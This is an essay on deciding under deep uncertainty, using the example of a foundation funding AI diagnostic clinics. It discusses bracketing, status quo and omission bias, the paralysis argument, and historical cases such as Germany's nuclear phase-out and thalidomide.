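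Elliott Thornley argues that even people who accept imprecise probabilities can rule out many options. Suppose the funder could also pay for a small, badly run version of the programme, worth 12 − 14 × *d* lives when *d* is in percentage points, which ranges from 40 lives saved to 30 lost. Maximality permits this option because it beats doing nothing when *d* is lowest and beats the full programme when *d* is highest. But it is never the best of the three. The funder would do better to draw lots, with a 14% chance of funding the full programme and an 86% chance of doing nothing. That lottery is worth 14% of 100 − 100 × *d*, or 14 − 14 × *d* lives, which is 2 more than the small programme whatever the value of *d*.

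This shows that not all options are on a par, which is enough to dispute DiGiovanni's conclusion. It does not settle whether the funder should fund the full programme or nothing, because each is best on part of the range. Thornley proposes choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one assignment, but Clifton, in his comments as a judge, calls this a thin form of support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be best on one assignment and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton also doubts that we can reliably tell which options are never best.

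Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace maximality's yes-or-no verdict with degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of half their widths. Doing nothing has a net value of exactly 0. The clinics range from −200 to 300, with a midpoint of 50 and half a width of 250, so their score is 50 ÷ 250 = 0.2. A score of 1 or more would mean that the ranges do not overlap, so 0.2 is a mild preference. The funder no longer faces a sudden change of verdict when one assignment enters or leaves the set. However, the score still depends on where the range ends. If *d* could be as high as 4 points, the midpoint would be 0 and the preference would vanish. Clifton similarly objects that the boundaries of our sets are too fuzzy for us to determine even a degree of preference.

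### Setting aside what nobody can compare

**Bracketing** means basing a decision on the effects one can compare and setting aside those one is clueless about. Many people already do this informally when they give to malaria charities without considering how their gift might affect the population in 2300. Kollin and colleagues formulate bracketing as a precise rule and apply it to a simplified version of Mogensen's choice between funding bednets and granting sick children's wishes. In this version, the donor's money affects one child at risk of malaria, one sick child who wants a wish granted, and future people, whose fate depends on whether the world runs out of resources.

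| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for a wish, the probability that resources run out is 30%, so the expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor pays for nets, the population may change, and the probability that resources run out could be anything from 30% to 80%. The expected value of the nets is 10 − 30 + 35 = 15 at 30% and 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 at 80%. Neither option is better across the whole range, so maximality permits either.

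The donor is clueless only about the effects on future people. Without those effects, the comparison is 10 for the nets against 1 for the wish, so the donor should buy nets.

On these numbers, bracketing gives a different answer from acting on the best guess. The nets do better than the wish only if the probability of running out is below 36%, a small part of the range. At the midpoint of 55%, the nets are worth −22.5, and a donor who acted on that guess would grant the wish. Kollin and colleagues chose the numbers to show the structure of the problem and attach little importance to the particular values. Still, anyone who adopts bracketing has to accept that it can favour an option that looks worse on most of the probability assignments they consider reasonable.

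If the large harm in the clinic example would fall entirely on people who never visit the clinics, bracketing favours funding. The funder sets those people aside, because they might be better or worse off, and counts only the 100 lives. This result depends on the range of *d* including zero. If the range were 0.01 to 3 points, the outsiders would be worse off on every assignment, and the funder could no longer set them aside. The total would then run from 99 lives saved to 200 lost, and bracketing would give no verdict. A tiny change at the edge of the range can therefore change the result here too.

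### Person by person, or the largest group

Bracketing has two versions. The **bottom-up** version considers each person separately, ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. The **top-down** version looks for groups whose combined welfare is clearly higher, lower or equal when the two options are compared. It uses only those groups for which adding any more people would make the comparison unclear. An option wins if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. Both versions favour the bednets, because the two children form the only such group.

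The versions have different implications in the next case, adapted from Kollin and colleagues with names added. Nobody has any idea how likely it is to rain.

| | Ana | Ben if it rains | Chloe if it rains | Ben if it is dry | Chloe if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Option A produces a total of 11 whether it rains or is dry, and option B a total of 20. An option that is better however things turn out is **statewise dominant**, and almost everyone agrees that we should choose it. But A is better for Ben if it rains and B is better for him if it is dry, and for Chloe it is the reverse. The bottom-up version removes Ben and Chloe and leaves only Ana, who prefers A. The top-down version considers all three together and selects B, which is clearly better for the group. Kollin and colleagues favour the top-down version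 for this reason. More generally, it agrees with ordinary expected-value reasoning whenever that reasoning gives a clear answer.

The pseudonymous entrant "Impartial Partially", who shared second place in the competition with Vinding, defends the bottom-up version. The entrant argues that our reasons for helping come from individual people, and that Ana is the only one here with a clear complaint. If nobody else can say that A is worse for them, it seems wrong to override her for the sake of a total that no one experiences.

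This is an attractive thought, but Ben and Chloe do have a complaint if they act together. If they agreed in advance to share whatever they got, B would give them 10 each and A would give them 5 each. Mogensen objects that whether anyone has a complaint depends on how we pick people out. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. DiGiovanni, by contrast, says the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he would rather count moments in people's lives than whole people.

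He is pessimistic about how much guidance any well-motivated version of bracketing will give. Bednets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we are clueless about the balance. Bracketing can set aside people for whom the effect is unclear, but it cannot set aside two groups with clear and opposite interests. Jim Buhler, whose *The Train to Arbitraryland* made the judges' shortlist, goes further and considers this kind of bracketing ad hoc. He thinks critics would do better to question DiGiovanni's factual claim about how coarse our knowledge is.

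### Cycles and value pumps

Both versions of bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Another case from *Bracketing Cluelessness*, again with names added and no information about the weather, involves two people and three options.

| | Ana | Ben if it rains | Ben if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Option B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Option C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ben, so A wins because it is better for Ana. It is also unclear whether B or C is better for Ben, so B wins for the same reason. But C is better for Ben than A in any weather, by at least 8, which outweighs Ana's loss of 2. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

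Many philosophers think that "better than" cannot run in a circle, just as "taller than" cannot. Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose without being a theory of which outcome is better. For cases where all three options are available, they suggest a rule that permits each of them but not a slightly worse copy of A.

The more practical objection is the **value pump**, a series of offers that leads someone to give up value for nothing. Suppose you hold A and know that three offers are coming. You can first swap A for A-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone. If you refuse, you can swap A for B, and if you refuse again, you can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, you would take C at the last offer because it beats A, so you would take B at the second offer because it beats C. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. But A-minus beats B, since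 it is still better for Ana, so you take A-minus, even though you could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

Kollin and colleagues avoid this by discarding any plan that ordinary expected-value reasoning rules out before they apply bracketing. This excludes keeping A to the end and taking A-minus, because C is better than either on every assignment. The remaining plans lead to B or C, and bracketing selects B. You therefore refuse the first offer and accept the second, which avoids the value pump.

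This stops the money pump, but it means choosing B over A-minus even though bracketing ranks A-minus above B. The paper argues that discarding bad plans should take priority, just as the top-down version gives priority to clear verdicts about the total. That seems reasonable, though it makes the theory less simple than the intuition behind it. The paper also leaves open whether its rule handles new information correctly. Learning more could change which effects a funder can compare, and the rule may not recommend gathering that information even when it obviously should. For a funder who could begin with a pilot programme, this is a more serious problem than being open to a series of strange trades.

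Brian Hedden also objects that if two options are hard to compare for Ben, the reasons on either side are not evenly balanced, so a small reason from Ana need not settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that he is assuming a model of weighing that they reject. On the bottom-up version, at least, an unclear effect on Ben provides no reason at all. Each side relies on its own account of how reasons combine, so neither argument is likely to persuade anyone who does not already accept the account behind it.

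### Does near-term good survive?

Longtermism is roughly the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing counts against it. We are usually more clueless about distant effects than about close ones, so a donor who sets aside the unclear effects will mostly be left with effects on people alive today.

Longtermists reply that some events would fix the course of history for a very long time, and that we can tell which of these are good or bad. Human extinction is the clearest example. Friederich helps defend near-term good against this reply by arguing that the routes from our actions to such events are so complicated that attempts to steer towards good ones may backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone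 build a weapon. Even warning people about catastrophic risks could give bad actors ideas.

If Friederich is right, a donor can't escape cluelessness by moving money from clinics to the prevention of catastrophes. This removes a reason to prefer catastrophe prevention to near-term aid, but a donor who buys bednets still has no idea whether they do more good than harm overall. The donor needs something like bracketing to explain why the children's lives should decide the matter, or could appeal to a different moral reason, such as a duty to help people in need. But non-consequentialists also give consequences some weight, so this appeal may bring the problem back.

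### When the harm could fall on the same patients

Bracketing works well for bednets because the people who clearly benefit are different from the people whose fate is unclear. With AI, the two groups may overlap. If useful AI also speeds up dangerous AI, and the danger comes within a few decades, some of its victims could be patients whom the clinics saved. Kollin and colleagues do not work through a case like this, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

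Suppose the clinics serve 20,000 patients. Saving 100 lives raises each patient's chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points. The large harm's effect on that chance depends on how many of its 10,000 deaths would be among these patients.

| Who would suffer the 10,000 deaths | Overall change in each patient's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Only people who never visit the clinics | +0.5 points |
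| A country of 10 million, including the patients, with equal risk for everyone | +0.497 to +0.502 points |
| Only the patients | −1 to +1.5 points |

If the harm kills only patients, it kills half of them. A rise of 3 percentage points in its probability then raises each patient's risk of dying from it by 1.5 points, and a fall of 2 points lowers that risk by 1 point. Nobody can say whether the programme is good for any of them. Neither version of bracketing then leaves anyone on whom to base a decision, and the funder is as clueless as before.

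When the danger is spread across a whole country, the patients share in it, but each patient's share is tiny compared with the benefit of a correct diagnosis. They are still clearly better off, so the funder can set aside the effects on other people and fund the clinics. Whether bracketing works therefore depends on how large the possible harm to each patient is compared with that patient's benefit. It is not blocked just because some of the people helped could also be harmed.

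Bracketing has an uncomfortable consequence for the worst risks. Suppose the programme might raise or lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that the change would be a thousandth of a percentage point. Each patient's chance of survival still rises by at least 0.499 points, so bracketing favours the clinics, even though the expected number of deaths could rise or fall by as many as 80,000. The rule does not depend on when people live, so it allows the funder to set aside living strangers as readily as people in the year 3000. Someone who accepts bracketing because the far future is hard to predict may not have meant to agree to that.

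The answer also changes if we divide lives into shorter pieces. Kollin and colleagues suggest that the units might be brief episodes in a person's life, or regions of space and time. A patient whom the tool saves this year clearly gains the next few years, even if the harm might cut off the years after that. With episodes as the units, the funder could count the early years, set aside the later ones, and fund the clinics even if all 10,000 deaths would be among the patients.

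But doctors should not bracket by episodes when treating a single patient. Suppose a painkiller will certainly help tonight, but might either damage or protect the patient's liver ten years from now, with serious evidence on both sides. Bracketing by episodes would favour giving the drug however bad the liver damage could be. The patient would presumably want the doctor to consider their whole life, and so would the patients in the clinics. A funder who relies on bracketing should therefore bracket by person rather than by episode, and needs at least a rough idea of how much of the possible harm would fall on the patients themselves.

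## Does doing nothing deserve special treatment?

A funder who can't tell whether the clinics would do more good than harm may decide to leave things as they are, because that feels safe. Maximality permits this, but it permits funding the clinics too. Many people go further and treat doing nothing as the option to fall back on whenever the effects of acting are unknown. The usual reply is that doing nothing has unknown effects as well:

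1. The foundation must either fund the programme or not fund it, and the future will differ depending on which it does.
2. Each of these futures contains effects that nobody can foresee.
3. Unknown effects are a reason against an option only if there is some reason to expect them to be worse than those of the alternative.
4. The mere fact that an option has unknown effects is no such reason, because the alternative has them too.
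5. So the mere fact that the programme has unknown effects is no reason to leave it unfunded.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precautionary rules on similar grounds, since precautions carry risks of their own.

The uncertainty in the clinic example is about the difference between running the programme and doing nothing, so it applies equally to both. The example can obscure this because it measures from a world without the programme, which gives doing nothing a value of exactly zero. When *d* could be anywhere from −2 to +3 percentage points, the programme might save 300 lives or lose 200, while doing nothing seems to involve no uncertainty. If we measure from a world with the programme instead, keeping it has a value of zero, and cancelling it might save 200 lives or lose 300.

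The argument does not show that the foundation should go ahead, or that the two sets of unknown effects are equally large. Suppose that between 390 and 410 patients will die of missed diagnoses without the programme, and between 150 and 450 with it. If every number in each range is equally likely, the programme saves 100 lives on average. A funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome might still decline, because 450 deaths are worse than 410. That is a legitimate reason, but it comes from comparing the ranges, and the range without the programme could be wider in a region where an epidemic may be spreading unnoticed.

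### The reversal test

People sometimes prefer an option just because it keeps things as they are, which psychologists call **status quo bias**. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% wanted to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% wanted to keep the less reliable service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that most people in both groups happened to have the service that suited them already, which suggests status quo bias.

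Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias and apply it to a safe method of raising human intelligence. Many people expect the method to do more harm than good, and most of them would also say that lowering intelligence would be bad. They must then think that intelligence is now at a **local optimum**, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most quantities have few such levels, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence were already at one. Under the test, people who reject both changes have to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

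We can ask the same about the pace of AI. If faster progress would be bad, would slower progress be good? People who campaign for a pause say yes, so they pass the test, as do people who want AI to go faster and think a slowdown would be bad. The test is harder for people who think either change would make things worse. The current pace depends on the supply of chips, the mood of investors, competition between companies and some regulation. Nobody chose it for being best for the world, so it would be surprising if it were.

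Someone in this position could answer in a few ways. They might say that the pace of AI is not a single quantity, and that they want diagnosis tools sooner and frontier AI later. They might mean very large changes, such as a total ban or a crash programme. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is weaker there, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Or they might doubt that the present pace is best but have no idea which way it should change. The reversal test has little force against them, because it applies to people who believe that speeding up and slowing down would both be bad.

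A second version, the **double reversal test**, starts with a poison in the water supply that will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years after they take it, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were originally. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. They think this version already allows for the costs and risks of change, because anyone who refuses to undo the improvement has taken them into account.

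Suppose the clinics lose some nurses to aid cuts, and the foundation pays for the AI tool to keep diagnosis as good as before. When the nurses later return, hardly anyone would remove the tool just to bring diagnosis back down to its earlier level. This suggests that better diagnosis is also good in clinics that never lost nurses. But if buying the tool drew investment into frontier AI, removing it years later would not undo that. A funder could be right to keep the tool and still have been wrong to buy it, so the double reversal test doesn't address this kind of indirect effect.

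### Reluctance to vaccinate

Doing nothing usually preserves the status quo, but sometimes someone has to act to prevent a change. **Omission bias** is a tendency to prefer harm caused by not acting to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, tested for it in four experiments with students. In the first, they told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some other children. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought a government should make vaccination compulsory.

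A vaccine that kills 9 children in 10,000 still saves one on balance. Yet only 9% of the students would accept 9 or more deaths from the vaccine, while 57% would accept between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept none. The rest gave no usable answer. When Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted 9 deaths. Many of the students therefore objected specifically to killing children who would otherwise have lived.

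The second experiment bears directly on unknown effects. Ritov and Baron used the answers of 24 students, who made decisions about vaccinating a child of their own and about a vaccination law. For their own child, the students accepted an average death rate of up to about 5.5 in 10,000 among vaccinated children. Ritov and Baron then told them that only 1 child in 100 was susceptible to the side effects, that no test could identify those children, and that the overall risk of death from the disease had not changed. This gave the students no new information they could use, but the average fell to about 4.4. When the susceptible children were those with a high level of a certain chemical in their bodies, it fell to 3.2. When the students heard instead that only some children were susceptible to dying from the disease, the average stayed at 5.5.

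A third experiment with 30 students produced the same pattern. Knowing that some unidentifiable children were at risk from the vaccine made 18 students less likely to vaccinate and 3 more likely. Knowing that some were at risk from the disease made 8 less likely and 10 more likely. The students counted missing information against acting but not against doing nothing, which is the mistake described in the inaction argument.

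The subjects were small groups of students making hypothetical choices. Some objected to compulsory vaccination itself, but this can't explain much, because the students in the second experiment gave similar answers about the law and about their own child. Ritov and Baron also write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% in the first experiment.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccination studies show an omission bias. One objection is that comparing two small probabilities is harder than choosing whether to vaccinate, so the answers may partly reflect confusion. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, studied real decisions about the whooping cough vaccine. They sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine.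 Omission bias seemed to affect those decisions too, but readers of such a magazine may not be typical parents.

The replication evidence is for a related study of blame, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reports a preregistered replication of its first experiment with 313 people recruited online. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing. Some participants read that he recommended the dressing, and others that he said nothing while his opponent ordered it. The first group judged him more immoral and more responsible, by roughly half a standard deviation. Contrary to what the researchers expected, participants associated more regret with saying nothing. The replication database kept by the open-science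 project FORRT lists no other replication of the 1991 study. So we have good evidence that people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, and weaker evidence about how much this affects what they choose to do.

### Reasons to keep what exists

A preference for existing arrangements can also be reasonable, for instance when the disruption of switching would outweigh the benefits of a better arrangement. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States switching to the metric system. In the clinics, staff would have to learn the tool and would make mistakes at first. But most of the disruption from a change happens only once, while the benefits last for years. It is also fairly easy to anticipate, so a funder can subtract the expected harm from the 100 lives and doesn't need a general rule in favour of doing nothing.

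Existing arrangements also have a track record. If clinics without AI had a 10% chance each year of causing some catastrophe, they would have only a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of going 50 years without one. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence that the annual risk is below 10%. It would not rule out an annual risk of 1%, since clinics would then have about a 60% chance of going that long without one. A new tool has no such record, and a cautious funder can reasonably take this into account.

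This evidence only helps if conditions stay the same. Bostrom and Ord mention our taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce but is now a health risk in rich countries. Clinics that are losing staff and aid money may not do as well in the next ten years as they did in the last fifty. The record also gives little support for keeping AI at its present pace, because no society has lived with that pace for long. If anything, it supports returning to an earlier pace.

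People are also held responsible more often for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Ritov and Baron accept that there is usually good reason for this, since someone who fails to act may not have known of the danger, while harmful acts more often involve bad intentions. It is also practical, because the person who caused a harm is easier to identify. If the tool gives fatal advice, the patient's family knows whom to hold responsible, but if a patient dies because nobody funded the tool, no foundation is more responsible than any other.

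But the rule can discourage useful work. Ritov and Baron point out that the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus caused a serious permanent injury in one in 310,000 doses, far less damage than whooping cough alone used to do. In 1987 its only American manufacturer was setting aside 70% of the price to cover injury claims. A company that decides not to make a vaccine owes no compensation to the children who fall ill. Accountability can explain why a company or foundation prefers not to act, but patients aren't necessarily better off as a result.

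### Doing harm and allowing it

The most serious argument for treating inaction differently is moral. According to the **doctrine of doing and allowing**, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm to happen. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a case from Philippa Foot. You are driving to the beach to save five people from the tide. Someone who can't get out of the way is on the only path that will get you there in time. Most people think it would be wrong to run over that person, even though the five will drown if you don't.

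Ritov and Baron think that the distinction between acting and doing nothing stops mattering when the decision-maker knows the consequences of both options. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, all picked at random from the same population. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. This is a strong argument, but it implies conclusions that many people would reject. In a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a town can buy an ambulance whose AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause a greater number of patients on board to die. The ambulance could raise everyone's chance of survival, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think that, intuitively, it would be wrong for the town to use it. Ritov and Baron would answer that our intuitions about such cases are what is in dispute.

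If the doctrine is right, unknown effects no longer cancel out. Suppose a death that the funder causes counts as much as *k* deaths that the funder prevents. In an earlier version of the clinic example, the programme was equally likely to raise the probability of the large harm by 4 percentage points or to lower it by 4. A rise costs 400 lives and a fall saves 400, so in expectation the programme causes 200 deaths and prevents 200, besides saving 100 lives directly:

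value of the programme = 100 + 200 − 200 × *k*

The funder should go ahead if *k* is 1, which makes the value 100, but not if *k* is 2, which makes it minus 100. When *k* is 2, step 3 of the inaction argument is false, because the programme's unknown effects count against funding it even though they are no worse than those of doing nothing.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen, whose paper appeared in *Philosophers' Imprint* in 2021, argue that people who reason this way should hardly do anything at all:

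1. Almost everything you do has a vast number of unforeseeable effects, good and bad. Driving to the supermarket changes who is born, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents while others prevent them.
2. You have no reason to expect the good effects to outweigh the bad ones.
3. Reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits.
4. So the unforeseeable effects count, on balance, against acting. As there are so many of them, they outweigh whatever good you can foresee.
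5. You should therefore do as little as possible.

They compare our situation to having a pair of magic dice. If you roll a low number, you save a life, and if you roll a high one, you kill someone. You get a dollar for rolling. They think going shopping is much like rolling these dice, which anyone who believes in the doctrine should refuse to do. Even a weak form of the doctrine can weigh heavily against the programme. Suppose a life lost counts only 1.01 times as much as a life saved (*k* = 1.01), and the programme has a million chance effects, half of which cost a life and half of which save one. Those effects then count against it by 500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 lives, or fifty times the direct benefit.

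MacAskill and Mogensen do not recommend paralysis. They think it is absurd, and that people who believe in the doctrine therefore have to give something up. They consider several ways out:

- **Ignore improbable effects.** On this reply, an effect doesn't count if its probability is below some threshold. But suppose that pressing a button has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person, and you then learn that it would kill a million. You would obviously have to think again.
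- **Blame the people in between.** Most distant effects of a shopping trip pass through other people's choices. But so does the harm when a dealer sells weapons to a dictator, and most of us think the dealer should refuse, even if the dictator will buy them elsewhere.
- **Point out that nobody is worse off in expectation.** Driving to the supermarket doesn't raise any particular person's overall risk of harm. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the ambulance, which also makes everyone safer but still seems wrong.

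A more promising reply is to be stricter about what counts as causing harm. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, from a forum discussion, points out that we may blame an arms dealer but not every supply chain that made a murder possible. Friederich's point about sensitive effects can explain why. Countless other people's acts are just as necessary for such effects, so on his view a shopper isn't responsible for a road death fifty years later. The dealer's weapons, however, will kill people in almost any circumstances. The dice are harder to classify, because the result depends on tiny movements of the hand but the responsibility isn't shared with many other people.

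This reply seems right, but someone who accepts it can't use the doctrine against the clinics merely because their effects are unknown. Either untraceable effects count as harm we do, in which case the doctrine forbids nearly everything, or they don't count and are no objection to the programme. The doctrine applies only where there is a particular reason to expect harm, as with investment in frontier AI, and there it can still make a difference. The funder who had 30% credence in a 3-point rise and 20% in a 1-point fall expected the programme to save 30 lives overall. In expectation it causes 90 deaths and prevents 20, besides saving the 100. If *k* is 2, the deaths it causes count double, and its value is 100 + 20 − 180 = −60.

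MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept a demanding duty to improve the far future, so that the distant good we aim at can outweigh the distant harm we might do. This works only if we can tell which actions improve the far future, and Friederich's examples of attempts that could backfire make that doubtful.

They also admit they are not completely sure the argument requires us to keep still, since keeping still can be a way of killing. For example, if an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who will suffocate unless you move, staying where you are is killing them, not merely letting them die. A foundation rarely keeps still anyway. If it turns down the clinics, it will invest the money or give it to someone else, and either choice has unforeseeable effects. The doctrine therefore gives the foundation no general reason to prefer turning the clinics down.

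### Is slowing AI down a way of killing people?

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, has made a popular version of the inaction argument. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he treats failing to pursue AI as a serious risk in itself, mainly because China might get ahead. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, he claims that people will die if AI is slowed down, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen stands to profit if people agree with him, which is a reason to check his estimate of the benefits, though not to reject it.

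Slowing AI has consequences, and these may include deaths. Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate how many lives would be lost to a delay. But calling those deaths murder ignores the difference between doing and allowing harm. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not kill the patients who die that year, whereas a factory that poisons their water does kill them. People who slow down research leave patients with a disease they already had, and the patients had no prior claim to a discovery that nobody had made.

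The distinction between causing harm and allowing it is less clear when a government uses force. Someone who stops an operation at gunpoint has harmed the patient, and banning a diagnostic tool that already works in clinics is somewhat similar. Slowing the training of frontier models is less similar, because it is uncertain whether those models would lead to cures, when, and for whom. Even so, a regulator should count the expected deaths from a delay against it, whether we say the delay causes those deaths or allows them.

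Anyone who says that people who slow AI down murder the patients it would have saved also has to say that people who speed it up murder anyone who dies because it came too soon. Andreessen would still have to show that fewer people will die if AI arrives sooner.

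## What happened when past technologies were held back or pushed ahead?

People have faced the same choice with power stations, medicines and industrial chemicals. Researchers have tried to measure the consequences of some of these decisions, and have found serious harm from both holding back and pushing ahead.

### Closing nuclear plants

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The country's other nuclear plants then stopped operating, and power companies burned fossil fuels instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that this switch made electricity more expensive, so people who lived nowhere near a reactor used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

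The effect of prices is hard to separate from everything else that changed after the disaster. The government also asked people to save electricity, and some may have turned down the heating for that reason. The closures did not make the deaths inevitable, since Japan could have kept the reactors shut and helped people pay for heating. A study of deaths in cold weather also leaves out illness caused by the extra smoke and any accidents that the closed reactors would have had.

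Germany responded to Fukushima by shutting about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) compared what followed with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. As Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022), the team trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019, including electricity demand, fuel prices, and wind and solar output. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would produce in each hour, with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the team allowed for faster investment in renewables.

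Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from fossil fuel pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. If an accident would cost €500 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the closures would have to lower its yearly probability by at least 0.6 percentage points (about one accident every 170 years) to justify a yearly cost of €3 billion, or 1.6 points (about one every 60 years) to justify €8 billion.

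The main weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors open. Investors might have built different power stations, and a model trained on actual German data could miss this. The benefits of closure are also hard to measure, as Deschenes acknowledges, because they are accidents that don't happen and waste that nobody has to store. Still, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate analysis of hourly generation data, also finds that the shutdown led to avoidable carbon emissions.

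The phase-out remained popular, with 81% of residents in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that this is partly because everyone can see a nuclear accident, and many Germans remember their fear after Chernobyl, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In October 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By 1960 some doctors had reported nerve damage in patients who took it, but it stayed on sale. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that the drug seemed to cause severe malformations in babies. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks, but by then it had disabled thousands of children.

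The United States mostly escaped because its drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the market at the time, although some doctors received it for experimental use. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety, partly because of the nerve damage. She did not know that the drug was harming babies in Europe, but her insistence on better evidence about one harm also protected people from this much worse one.

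Congress responded to the scandal by tightening the law in 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also required them to show that it worked and to submit their plans for testing it on people, and it removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's time to reject a drug (Peltzman 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*). Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating exaggerated claims and high prices since 1959, so much of the law dealt with a problem that had little to do with thalidomide. But Peltzman doubts that it would have passed without the scandal.

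Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Critics later called this slowdown the **drug lag**. To estimate how much of it the law had caused, Peltzman built a statistical model from data for 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. By the model's estimate, companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962 without the new law. They actually introduced an average of 25 fewer, and he attributes the whole difference to the law.

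This is a lot to conclude from a model fitted to 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 before the law passed. The model accounts for that fall and predicts a recovery, but someone who thought chemists were running out of easy discoveries would not have expected one.

A comparison with Britain provides better evidence, because British chemists would have run out of easy discoveries too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman thinks this may understate the effect, since British companies also sold drugs in America and may have abandoned some that would have cost too much to get approved there.

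Peltzman estimates that patients lost far more from missing out on effective new drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, and that the law cost them as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. But the paper leaves out drug safety, which he discussed in a longer study, so its estimate doesn't show whether the law prevented another disaster like thalidomide. Most people would want to know that before calling the law a mistake.

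*Peltzman Revisited* extends the argument to 2020, when regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines much faster than usual. It calls the net benefits unprecedented, because the vaccines improved health and changed the course of the wider economy. Manufacturers still ran large randomised trials before the vaccines went into general use, so at least some of the usual delay must come from something other than testing. However, few drugs get the money and attention that governments gave those vaccines.

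### Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped develop both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Both did enormous harm, but people in the 1920s had far more reason to worry about lead than about CFCs.

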